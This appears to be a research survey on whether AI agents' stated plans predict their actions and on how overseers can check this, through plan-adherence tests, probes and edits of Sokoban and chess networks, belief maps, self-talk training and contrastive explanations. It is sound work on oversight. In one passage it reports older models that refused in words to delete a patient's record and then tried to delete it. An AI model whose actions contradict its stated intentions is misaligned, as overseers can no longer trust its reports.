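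Following the plan sometimes kept a model from fixing a bug. In some runs, the model wrote a test as the plan required, but the test was faulty, and the model kept changing its patch without ever passing it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug. Each model had between 4 and 16 bugs that it consistently fixed without the plan and consistently failed to fix with it, although it may also have seen some of those fixes in training. Still, every model fixed fewer bugs overall without the plan.

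An agent can also match its plan without being guided by it. When the team deleted the plan from the instructions, Devstral-small still went through most of the same phases, and its success fell only slightly. When told to patch first and write the test afterwards, it usually wrote the test first anyway. It therefore matched the standard plan well partly because of habits from training. An overseer who saw only runs with the standard plan would have overestimated how much the plan guided the agent.

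Long runs seem to weaken a plan's influence, because error messages and file contents pile up after it. Liu and colleagues tried to counter this by repeating the plan every five steps. All four models then fixed more bugs, although only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan noticeably more closely. These models are well behind today's best, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern.

### Plans that agents write themselves

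In a test published in September 2026, Oota and colleagues had three models (DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4) each write a plan and pass it as text to an ordinary executor, which chose one action at a time in response to what it observed. A program then matched the plan's steps to the recorded actions. A run counted as following the plan only if every step the program could check appeared in the declared order, though other actions could occur in between.

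The runs came from ALFWorld, two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages of runs that kept to the plan among the three models.

| Tasks | All runs | Plans of 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
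| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

The strict criterion explains part of the decline with length, because a single missing step fails the whole run. If an agent has an 85% chance of carrying out each step in its place, it will fully carry out 44% of five-step plans and 20% of ten-step plans. The decline in ALFWorld is steeper, so something else must contribute, perhaps that harder tasks tend to have longer plans. The criterion also counts sensible revisions as failures. Some agents had said they would adapt the plan as they went, but the program still compared their actions with the original steps.

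Even so, an overseer who reads an eight-step plan from one of these agents shouldn't expect to see those eight steps. The team's solution was to write executors that enforce the plan. One carries out a fixed list of steps, and one revises the remaining steps after each observation. Another splits the task into sub-goals and hands them to separate workers. The last writes up to four plans, tries each from a fresh start, and keeps the result that a language model judges best. DeepSeek-V4 succeeded at the following rates:

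| How the agent used its plan | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| As text for an ordinary executor | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Fixed steps, enforced | 55.6% | 37.2% |
| Steps revised after each observation | 63.3% | 39.5% |
| Sub-goals for separate workers | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| Several plans tried, best result kept | 91.8% | 40.0% |

The paper's main reported improvements are from 48% to 92% and from 36% to 44%, but little of this comes from making the agent follow a plan. Enforcing a fixed list, which would make the displayed plan most reliable, added about 8 points in ALFWorld and 1 point on SWE-bench Verified. The agent that reached 92% could try a task three or four times. Giving the ordinary executor three attempts and the same judge narrowed the gap but still left it 12 to 38 points behind in ALFWorld, depending on the model. Outside a simulator, an agent often can't start again,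 because some actions, such as sending an email or breaking a plate, can't be undone.

The version with sub-goals is more encouraging for overseers because it works through a plan that they could see in advance. But because it was limited to 24 actions per task, it completed every step of the plan in only 37% of ALFWorld tasks with DeepSeek-V4. It succeeded in 84% of tasks, so it must often have reached the goal before finishing the plan. The plan would have shown an overseer the correct order of work, but it would often have included steps that the agent didn't carry out.

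### How to decide whether an action matches

Such percentages depend on how researchers match words to actions. Oota and colleagues asked two people to read 100 ALFWorld runs and judge whether each had kept to its plan. They agreed on 71 runs, compared with about 55 expected by chance. The program's judgments matched each person's about as well as the two people's matched each other. One published run shows why it is hard to judge whether an agent kept to its plan. The plan was to fetch one pillow, put it on the sofa, and then find and fetch the other. The agent went to the sofa first, found both pillows on an armchair, and evidently tried to pick up the second while still holding the first. It then moved them one at a time. One reader might say the agent followed the plan with a few detours, while another might say it tried a different plan and failed.

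An agent can appear to contradict its stated plan because the program comparing the two misreads the plan. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em and compared the decision each model stated in its reasoning with the move it then made. When a program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one, Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to contradict itself in 26.4% of cases. When the program instead read a required line with "DECISION" followed by the model's choice, the rate was 0.7%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 22.0% to 1.8%.

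The models hadn't been acting against their decisions. The program had often picked up a move that a model mentioned while reasoning instead of the one it chose. The phrase search also found a decision in only 51% of Haiku's responses, compared with 95% for the explicit line. A developer who wants to check an agent's plans should therefore ask for them in a format a program can read before drawing conclusions about the agent's honesty.

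The link between reasoning and decision was much weaker. In another run, Wang made the models write down their estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in as a share of the pot, and a rule for comparing the two. The rule was to fold if the chance was lower than the price, raise if it exceeded the price by more than 5 percentage points, and otherwise call. In one case Haiku wrote a chance of 42%, a price of 16.7% and the correct rule, which required a raise, but then decided to call because the hand had only "marginal strength".

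Such misapplied rules made up about a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify, but only 8% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Haiku's mistake was too cautious in 99.5% of these cases, which suggests a preference for safe moves rather than difficulty with arithmetic. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut these mistakes from 13.9% to 6.8% of all decisions.

The decision line therefore predicts Haiku's next move better than the reasons above it. An overseer who applied the stated rule to the stated numbers would have expected a raise. But the model writes the decision line immediately before it acts, with no new observation in between, so the 0.7% can't be extended to ten-step plans. Some agents also don't act on what they have just written. In a small test reported in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026), several older models refused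 in words to delete a patient's record and then tried to delete it.

### When the planner and the actor see different things

In some systems, one language model, the planner, writes a sub-goal and another, the actor, chooses the actions. The actor can follow the sub-goal and still do something that doesn't fit the planner's plan, because the two models have interpreted the same scene differently. Li, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) call this planner-actor state mismatch in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*. In one Sokoban puzzle, the box had to go right and then up. The actor misread the box as being one column further right than it was, pushed it right twice, and got it stuck.

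To detect such mismatches, the team had both models report what they saw in a fixed format each time the planner handed over to the actor. In Sokoban, the report covered the number of boxes, targets and completed targets, and what lay on each side of the player. A program then compared the two reports field by field. Among failed runs in Sokoban and MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, 85.0% contained at least one mismatch. The actor failed to pursue its sub-goal in 31.1% of failed runs, and 8.4% involved a lack of planning or execution ability. A run could fall into more than one of these categories.

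The 85% figure alone doesn't show that mismatches cause failures, because a run counts if it contains even one disagreement. Even when the same model played both roles, the reports differed in 26.5% of handovers for Claude Opus 5 and 41.6% for GPT-5.6-sol. At the lower rate, a run with five independent handovers would contain at least one mismatch 79% of the time, whether it succeeded or failed.

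Li and colleagues got better evidence by changing what the models knew. When they gave true facts about the scene to both the planner, GPT-5.6-sol, and the actor, the smaller GPT-5.6-terra, mismatches fell from 61.9% to 7.3% of handovers and success rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. Because true facts help the models both agree with each other and be right, this experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement. In another experiment, the team kept the image, the sub-goal and the actor the same and varied only the extra information. When the sub-goal was impossible, GPT-5.6-sol as actor handed control back for a new plan 0.4% of the time without extra information, 94.5% of the time with relevant facts about the scene, and 0.1% of the time with random facts in the same format. An agent that misreads its surroundings may therefore fail to revise its plan when it should.

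Checking whether the agent follows its plan would miss most of these mismatches. Of the runs in which the actor pursued every sub-goal, 82.9% still contained a mismatch. An overseer who reads "push the upper box onto the target" and sees the actor push a box has no reason to suspect that the two models report different positions for the box. Showing the overseer both reports would reveal the difference. However, the models write these reports only when asked, and the reports may differ from the information the models act on.

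The team's remedy is to pause the action whenever the reports conflict, send the conflicting fields to both models, and let them discuss what they see. This raised the GPT pair's success rate in MiniGrid from 38.6% to 54.4%. The method needs no outside source of truth, but the two models can agree on something false.

### Choosing the actions that fit the plan

Robots have a similar problem when one network produces both the plan and the movements. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, and some versions first write a short plan. The robot can write a correct plan and still make the wrong movement. In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, a robot writes that it needs to pick up the soup, then grasps the cream cheese. On tasks like those in training, the model's written plans were always correct in one test, and most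 failures came from the movements.

The SEAL method makes the robot check its movements before carrying them out. After the model writes the next step of its plan, it generates ten possible action sequences. A simulator predicts where each would lead, up to the point where the model would stop to write again. GPT-4o then compares the predicted final image with the written step to assess whether the step would be complete. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

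On familiar LIBERO tasks, SEAL raised success by 8%, to between 94% and 97%. On new combinations of familiar skills, such as putting two items in a basket that had never gone in together during training, it did up to 15% better than earlier methods. With a different camera angle and background, success fell to 45%, still more than 17% above the next-best method.

Wu and colleagues call their goal faithfulness, meaning that the outcome matches the written plan. SEAL also strengthens the plan's causal effect on the outcome. If someone changed "soup" to "cream cheese" in the plan, GPT-4o would reject the sequences that pick up the soup, and the robot would do something else. The plan works like the critic in *Verify2Act*, but filters movements instead of plans.

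SEAL can only choose among the sequences the model generates. If each has a 20% chance of achieving the written step, at least one of ten will do so 89% of the time, but if each has a 2% chance, that falls to 18%. The checker's mistakes also matter more when good sequences are rare. If GPT-4o approves 95% of good sequences and 5% of bad ones, an approved sequence is good 83% of the time when 20% of all sequences are good, but only 28% of the time when 2% are. Plan and movement would therefore match least often in unfamiliar scenes, where an overseer most needs to rely on the match.

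SEAL's predictions in the experiments were also nearly perfect, because it made them with a copy of the simulator in which the robot acted. A robot in a real kitchen would need a learned world model or a detailed digital replica. The world models in *WorldFailBench* often missed the small changes that made a policy fail. With such a model, SEAL could approve a movement because the predicted image shows the soup in the gripper, when the real gripper would close on the cream cheese.

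## Agents that keep no record of a plan

DRC and IMPALA, two of the agents in Chung and colleagues' Sokoban experiment, produce no rollouts to show an overseer. Researchers have tried to recover something similar from such agents by running a copy of the agent in a simulator, recording during training which futures its estimates are based on, decoding planned moves from inside the network, or training the agent to report on itself.

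### What a value leaves out

Many agents without a planner rely on an action-value function, written Q(s, a). It estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The estimate discounts later rewards by γ, as in the test of MuZero's model. The agent normally takes the action with the highest value.

In Q-learning, a common way to learn these values, the agent starts with a table of zeros. After each step it corrects one entry:

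Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, a* is the action with the highest value there, and α sets the size of the correction. The rule represents all expected future reward as a single number, Q(s′, a*), which doesn't preserve the states that contributed to it.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, use a small example to show that an agent's values may not reveal what it will do. The agent starts in a state where it can go up or down, and neither move earns anything. In either resulting state, one action earns 2 and the other earns 1. With no discounting (γ = 1), both moves and the starting state are worth 2, so someone who sees only the starting state's value can't tell which way the agent will go. From this, Yau and colleagues derive a theorem that if an environment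 has several optimal policies, no post-hoc method can recover the future that an agent's values refer to.

The proof supports a narrower conclusion than the theorem's wording suggests. It shows that the agent's future actions cannot be read from a value, but someone who has the agent's full policy, including its tie-breaking rule, can run a copy in a simulator and see it go up. If the policy breaks ties at random, there is no single expected route, and repeated runs will show each route about half the time.

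Such forward simulation needs no access to the agent's internals. An accurate simulation can predict actions very well without being the reason for them, as Chung and colleagues' experiment showed. In a random environment, the simulation must be run many times, because an accident that happens in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 of them.

Simulation also can't recover the experience that produced the agent's values. Suppose engineers had trained the hospital robot by Q-learning, with travel time as a penalty, and its values at the fork were −70 for the left corridor and −55 for the right. The −70 could be an average of trips that took 40 seconds and trips that took 100 because a cart blocked the way. It could also come from trips that all took 70 seconds because of a temporary ramp. In both cases the robot turns right, and a simulation shows the same trip. To judge whether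 the −70 is out of date, an engineer needs to know what kind of trips produced it.

### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues' solution is to record the missing information while the agent learns. Alongside each value Q(s, a), their method keeps a table H(s, a), which they call a belief map. It has an entry for every combination of state and action that might follow, and each entry estimates how often that combination will occur, with later occurrences discounted by γ. The update rule copies the one for Q:

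H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α · (1(s, a) + γ · H(s′, a*) − H(s, a))

The reward r has become 1(s, a), a table with a 1 for the present state and action and 0 everywhere else. Where the Q rule adds up rewards, this rule adds up visits. A belief map is consistent with the values if multiplying every expected visit by its reward R gives back Q:

Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[x, b] · R(x, b), over all states x and actions b

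In the two-route example with α = 0.5, suppose the agent has twice gone up and then earned 2. The map for "up" then contains 0.75 visits to the first move and 0.25 to the rewarded one. The value is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which matches the Q rule. With more trips, both entries approach 1 and the value approaches 2. The map for "up" never contains a visit to the lower route, so it shows that the value comes from the upper route, which the number 2 alone doesn't show.

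We can prove by induction that the two always agree. They agree at the start because every entry in both tables is zero. Suppose they agree before some update. If we multiply each term in the rule for H by the rewards and add up, 1(s, a) becomes r, H(s′, a*) becomes Q(s′, a*), and H(s, a) becomes Q(s, a). The result is the Q-learning rule, so they still agree after the update. The proof requires the reward to depend only on the state and action. In blackjack, the reward for stopping also depends on the dealer's cards, so the team added separate end states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

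A map can be consistent with a value and still be wrong. A false map for "up" that put all its visits on the lower route would also give 2. The real map is trustworthy because it went through the same updates as the values, using the same experience. But it has no influence on what the agent does, so editing it would leave the action unchanged, whereas different experience would have changed both the map and the action. A belief map therefore describes where a value came from, but it isn't causally faithful in the way that a planner's rollout can be.

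The guarantee no longer holds when neural networks replace the tables. Yau and colleagues train one network for the values and another for the maps. Both start with random weights, so they usually disagree at the start and the induction has no base case. The inductive step may also fail, because changing a network's weights to correct one entry shifts other entries, and the two networks may not shift in matching ways. Yau and colleagues find the resulting maps informative, but they warn that a wrong one could lead engineers to make harmful corrections or blame the wrong party for an accident. Tables are practical only for small problems. One of the paper's test environments, a simulated taxi with 500 states and 6 actions, has 3,000 combinations of state and action, so a full set of maps has 9 million entries.

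Yau and colleagues used blackjack to compare a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded experience. In one situation, the player's cards add up to 7, the dealer shows a 5, and the player takes another card. A forward simulation deals cards at the game's true odds. The poorly trained agent's belief map reflects its limited experience and gives too much weight to going bust, so the agent stops taking cards too early. A simulation would show that the agent is too cautious, but an engineer would need the map to see that the cause is an exaggerated risk of going bust, which more varied training hands might correct.

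The map and the simulation can differ even when the agent is trained well. When an agent balanced a pole on a cart, the simulation produced the same future every time, while the map spread its visits over many states. The agent received only rough ranges for the position and speed of the cart and pole. Many exact situations fall within the same ranges but develop differently, and the map averages over them.

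Belief maps also don't show the order of events. A map from early in a trip shows the taxi's drive to the passenger and its drive to the destination on top of each other.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Researchers can look for a plan in an already trained network's activations, the numbers it computes while choosing a move. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. They train the probe on recorded games, where they know what the agent did later.

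Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied such probes to a DRC agent, whose memory consists of three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. The team guessed that a plan might consist of two facts about each square:

- whether the agent will step onto it again, and from which direction
- whether the agent will push a box off it again, and in which direction

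Each probe received only the network's 32 activations for one square. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, is high only if the probe finds most of the relevant cases and raises few false alarms. In the middle layer, the probes for box pushes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction. Probes that received the square itself instead of the activations scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth, but they are a weak baseline because a single square gives few clues about the future. When both kinds of probe also received the eight surrounding squares, the scores were 0.93–0.94 with the activations and 0.40–0.42 with the board. The network had evidently already computed much of what the probes were trained to predict.

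When the probes' outputs are drawn on the board as arrows, they mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues also watched these routes develop. They built levels with one box next to a target at the entrance of a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. In the examples with the longest corridors, the arrows at first showed a plan to make this mistake. When the team made the agent wait before moving, the arrows extended from the far end back towards the entrance, and the planned first push changed once they reached it. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no extra steps for corridors of length 2 and three for corridors of length 14.

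To test whether the agent uses these arrows, the team edited them. It designed levels with a short and a long route, then changed the activations so that a probe would decode "never" on the short route and an arrow towards the long one. When the team edited the agent's own path, the agent solved 90–99% of levels by the long route, depending on the layer, compared with 28–34% after random edits of similar size. When the team edited a box's route, the figures were 56–81% and 4–32%. The agent usually followed the particular alternative that the team had edited in, which is the kind of evidence still missing for predicted robot videos. However, the team built the levels by hand and had to renew the "never" signals at every step.

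Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of actions, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes given the board, so the team rejected the idea. The result rules out only a list that a linear probe can read, but it suggests that the plan represents locations more than the order of actions. An overseer could therefore see where each box should go without knowing which box the agent will move first.

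### From prediction to mechanism

An agent may not use information that a probe can decode from it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) compared how well several probes predicted a similar network's behaviour with how often editing the probes' answers changed that behaviour. The "best case" column counts an edit as successful if any of the alternatives the team tried worked.

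| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 0.86 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 0.74 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 0.54 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted about as well as the one for the agent's direction, and editing either had little effect. A display based on them would often be right about what happens next, but it might show a by-product of the decision. The probe for box directions predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and editing the directions it decoded often redirected the boxes. But when the team stopped making edits that favoured a poor plan, the network usually found a better one and followed it.

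A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that probes weren't needed for this network. Of its 96 channels (grids of activations that cover the board), 59 directly represent future paths. One channel, for example, is active wherever a box will later move down. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements redirected it in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% using the probe. The old probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The remaining failures occur because the edited channels matter only when the agent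 isn't pushing a box.

The team then found that some of the network's weights start a path at the boxes and the targets, and others extend it from both ends, one square at a time. Walls produce negative signals that travel back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

With this much detail, an engineer can see that the network usually takes the shorter of two routes because the ends of a short route tend to connect sooner, and not because it compares their lengths, as an observer might assume. The team used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer route. Whether the process counts as search is less settled. Bush and colleagues think the agent evaluates its plans, while the 2024 study reports, with low confidence, no sign that the network assigns a value to each of several plans and picks the highest.

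### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban suits this research because the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Chess is a harder test. The program Leela Chess Zero normally uses tree search, but its policy network plays strongly without it, choosing a move in a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether this network considers later moves. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again.

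The team ran the network on a puzzle and replaced its activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position. When that square was where the follow-up move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by an average of 1.88, for example from a probability of 50% to 13%. For the most influential unrelated square, the average drop was 0.55. A probe also predicted the follow-up move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. The network therefore uses information about a move it can't play yet.

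*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found faint traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh, counting both players' moves. These traces depended heavily on the type of position. The network also represents alternative lines. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one line, the network often chose the other.

But a network can look ahead correctly and still play a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports an experiment in which the network's intermediate layers were converted into move choices. In 8,648 puzzles, some earlier layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. The look-ahead was working in these puzzles too, and probes could decode the correct follow-up with up to 79% accuracy. In one position with a forced checkmate in two, the network gave the correct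 first move a probability of 5.8%. Cutting a single internal connection that carries information about the follow-up reduced this to 1.0%, so the look-ahead had raised the move's probability, but other influences outweighed it.

Those influences seem to be a learned preference for safe play. Most of the missed solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues reduced the weight that a late layer gives to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the missed puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously missed and miss 129 that it had previously solved.

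A screen that displayed only the decoded line would show an overseer a sacrifice followed by checkmate, and then the program would make a quiet move. An intervention that shifts the probabilities proves that a decoded plan contributes to the decision, but not that the network will follow it. The screen would also need to show the move the network is about to make, so that the overseer could see when it differs from the plan.

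Results for language models are more limited. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of rhyme, used linear probes to predict upcoming tokens (words or parts of words) in general text as a control. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from how common each token is. Results may differ for an agent with a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded the next of four possible moves from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Decoding sequences of up to four moves worked better after the model had written out its reasoning, while decoding longer sequences worked better before it had done so. Reading the activations at a single point may therefore not capture both the next move and the overall route.

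### Training an agent to listen to its own reports

All these methods examine the agent from outside. In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) instead train an agent to report what it believes and to act on the report. Many systems already have a decoder, a component that translates the agent's memory into a readable message. Since the agent never reads the message, changing it has no effect on the agent's behavior. Feeding the message back into the agent hardly helps, because the agent already has the same information in its memory and learns to ignore the message.

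In causal self-talk, the agent needs its message because training sometimes resets its memory to its state at the start of the episode, leaving it only its latest message and the current observation. The team tried three ways to train the agent to use the message. The first rewards the agent for doing well after the reset, the second trains it to rebuild the lost memory, and the third trains it to choose the actions it would have chosen without the reset.

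The test used a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contained a duck with one of four made-up labels, such as "dax" or "gavagai". The agent had to collect the duck with a given label, so it helped to remember where each one was. The labels had a 10% chance of being shuffled between rounds. In its messages, the agent stated where it believed each label was, and the team trained these messages to match the true locations.

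In normal operation, messages from ordinary decoders matched the next room the agent visited about as well as messages from self-talk did. But when the team inserted a message that placed the wanted duck in a random room, agents trained with self-talk, especially those trained by reward, went to the named room much more often than agents with ordinary decoders, even when those agents received their own messages. When the labels changed every round, inserting the correct locations also raised the self-talk agents' rewards.

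The results were weaker when the message was a sentence about a single label instead of a list covering all four. With sentences, the method that rebuilds the lost memory either disrupted learning or had no effect. Roy and colleagues also note that reward training may have worked so well because the agent needed an accurate message for this task. In other tasks, a misleading or incomplete message might earn the agent just as much reward.

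A more serious limit is that the team reset the agent's memory whenever it inserted a message. The test therefore shows that an agent with no other information follows the message, but not that the message guides an agent whose memory is intact, as it is when an overseer reads the message. A stricter test would keep the memory intact, insert a message that conflicts with it, and see whether the agent follows the memory or the message. The message also has to contain everything that matters for the task, which is feasible in a task with four ducks but not in a hospital. It reports beliefs, such as where a duck is, but not plans. Roy and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to goals and plans if suitable training data existed.

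### What each method can establish

| Method | What it requires | What it can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | The finished policy and an accurate simulator | What the agent will probably do | Whether any prediction of this influenced the choice |
| Belief map | Recording throughout training | Which expected visits add up to a value, guaranteed only for tables | In what order events should happen |
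| Probe | Activations and recorded behaviour | That information about later moves is present | Whether the agent uses it |
| Probe with interventions | The ability to edit activations | That the information affects the action | Whether it will outweigh other influences this time |
| Causal self-talk | A change to training, and labels for the messages | That the agent can act on its own message | Whether it relies on the message when its memory is intact |

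Forward simulation is usually enough for someone approving a single trip, but an engineer who wants to change the robot's behaviour needs one of the other methods. If the robot avoids the left corridor because of a ramp that is no longer there, a belief map could reveal this, but only if someone recorded it during training. Otherwise, probes can search the finished network for a planned route, and interventions can test whether that route affects what the robot does. This takes far more work than reading a planner's log. Bush and colleagues had to guess in advance which facts the network might represent, and a probe for the wrong facts would have missed the plan.

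An auditor's options depend on what the developer saved. If the developer kept the exact policy, its memory at the time and the original sensor data, the auditor can recompute the activations and apply a probe months later. An auditor who has only a video of the robot turning right can't recompute the activations or run a faithful simulation, so any explanation would have to be a post-hoc rationale.

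## Explaining why the agent rejected an alternative

A nurse who sees a robot turn right when it usually goes left may want to know why it didn't go left today, rather than get a full account of the turn. According to Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things to one another, people who ask for an explanation normally want to know why one thing happened rather than another, often without stating the alternative. The alternative is called the foil, and an answer that addresses it is a contrastive explanation. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" can mean "rather than leave it closed", "rather than open the window" or "rather than let Michael open it", and each version needs a different answer.

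The rollout for the robot's chosen route can't explain why it rejected the other one. According to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), the explanation has to name a causal difference between what happened and the foil, which here is taking the left corridor. The rollout for the right corridor shows a clear 55-second trip, but the nurse knows that the left corridor normally takes 40 seconds. The difference is the cart, which appears only in the rollout for the left corridor. The nurse doesn't need to hear about the battery level or the ward's location, because these are the same for both routes. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that contrastive questions are often easier to answer because nobody has to find all the causes.

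### Planning again with the alternative

*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) considers planners that work from a hand-written model of the available actions and their conditions and effects. It lists six questions a person might ask: why the planner did something, why it didn't do something else, why its plan is cheaper or safer than the person's, why something can't be done, why it needs to replan, and why it doesn't need to.

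They propose answering "why not something else?" by running the plan up to the point in question, inserting the action the person suggested, and letting the planner continue from there. They point out that the planner may undo the inserted action. If the nurse asks why the robot didn't turn left, the planner might send it left for three seconds, then turn it back and take it down the right-hand corridor. For a useful comparison, the explainer has to require a route through the whole left-hand corridor.

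| Plan | Predicted time |
|---|---|
| The robot's own plan (right corridor) | 55 seconds |
| Must begin with a left turn | 61 seconds |
| Must go through the left corridor | 100 seconds |
| Must go through the left corridor, with the cart deleted from the model | 40 seconds |

The left corridor would take 45 seconds longer than the right. With the cart deleted, the left corridor would be 15 seconds faster, so the cart adds 60 seconds.

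Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, turn this idea into a general method. They first showed 15 people videos of plans and collected 168 questions. About 90% were contrastive questions about particular decisions, most often why the plan included a certain action at all. Their program translates such a question into a constraint, adds it to the model, runs the same planner again and displays the two plans side by side. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) specifies that the comparison should show which actions stayed, which disappeared, which are new, and how the plans differ in cost.

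In Krarup and colleagues' example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets. Tom prepares the shelves and Jerry carries both pallets, and the plan takes 20.0 time units. A user asks why Tom doesn't pick up the second pallet, since Tom passes it early in the plan. If Tom has to pick it up, the plan takes 23.5 units. A robot can't prepare a shelf while holding a pallet, so Tom prepares the destination shelf first and comes back for the pallet, while Jerry waits for Tom to clear the way.

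Planners can satisfy such constraints in unhelpful ways. When the user asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the planner adds that step but never uses the shelf, and the plan takes 23.0 units. If a stricter constraint requires the step to contribute to the goal, the plan takes 29.0 units, and Tom uses the shelf only to put a pallet down and immediately pick it up again. Preparing shelf 4 therefore adds 3 or 9 units, depending on the constraint, and neither plan uses the shelf sensibly.

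Showing that an alternative is worse may also leave the reason unclear. Fox and colleagues describe a plan in which one rover samples a rock while another takes a photograph and samples soil. When they barred the first rover from sampling the rock, the plan took 63 time units instead of 53, and that rover did nothing. Requiring it to do something only added a pointless drive. The reason was in the problem description, which specifies that the first rover can't reach the soil site and that only the other rover has the right camera for the photograph.

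These methods compare plans without examining how the planner found them. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can't directly address the planning process, because the method works with any planner and only runs it again. The new plan may be better than the original, since many planners stop at a good plan without proving that it is the best. In that case, the original choice had no good justification. In tests with randomly generated questions, the median extra planning time stayed below four seconds, although one question added almost two minutes.

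Questions about replanning can have causally faithful answers. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle whose software keeps a list of the facts its plan depends on. At time 215, the vehicle discovered that two points on its route were not connected. A step planned for time 401 needed that connection, so the software called for a new plan. An overseer who is told about the lost connection learns what actually caused the replanning.

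### Correcting the person's model

The nurse may be surprised only because they don't know about the cart. Model reconciliation treats an explanation as a correction to the person's model of the situation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call a set of corrections E complete if it makes the agent's plan the best one in the person's corrected model. If H is the person's original model, this means

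cost of the agent's plan in (H + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (H + E)

A minimal complete explanation is the smallest set of model differences that makes the agent's choice optimal in the human's updated model. In the nurse's model, the left corridor takes 40 seconds and the right one takes 55. Suppose the robot's model also includes a cart that adds 60 seconds on the left and a slow door there that adds 30. Mentioning the cart is enough, because the left corridor then takes 100 seconds in the nurse's model.

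This explanation is true, but the nurse could wrongly conclude from it that moving the cart would make the robot turn left. The left corridor would still take 70 seconds because of the door, so the robot would still turn right. The smallest correction that makes a plan look best to a person doesn't necessarily identify a change that would alter the agent's choice. Someone who wants to influence the robot needs to know about both obstacles.

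Chakraborti and colleagues tested the approach in a mock search-and-rescue task. Twenty-two people each explained 12 routes to a teammate by marking changes on the teammate's outdated map. When asked to show that the route was correct and optimal, most marked every difference between the teammate's map and their own. When also asked to use as little information as necessary, most gave minimal complete explanations.

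Another 27 people then played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who requested an explanation mostly judged correctly. After a complete explanation the correct answer was always "optimal", so blind trust in the robot would have earned the same points. Better evidence comes from the cases where the explanation established only that the route would work, because people mostly judged those correctly too.

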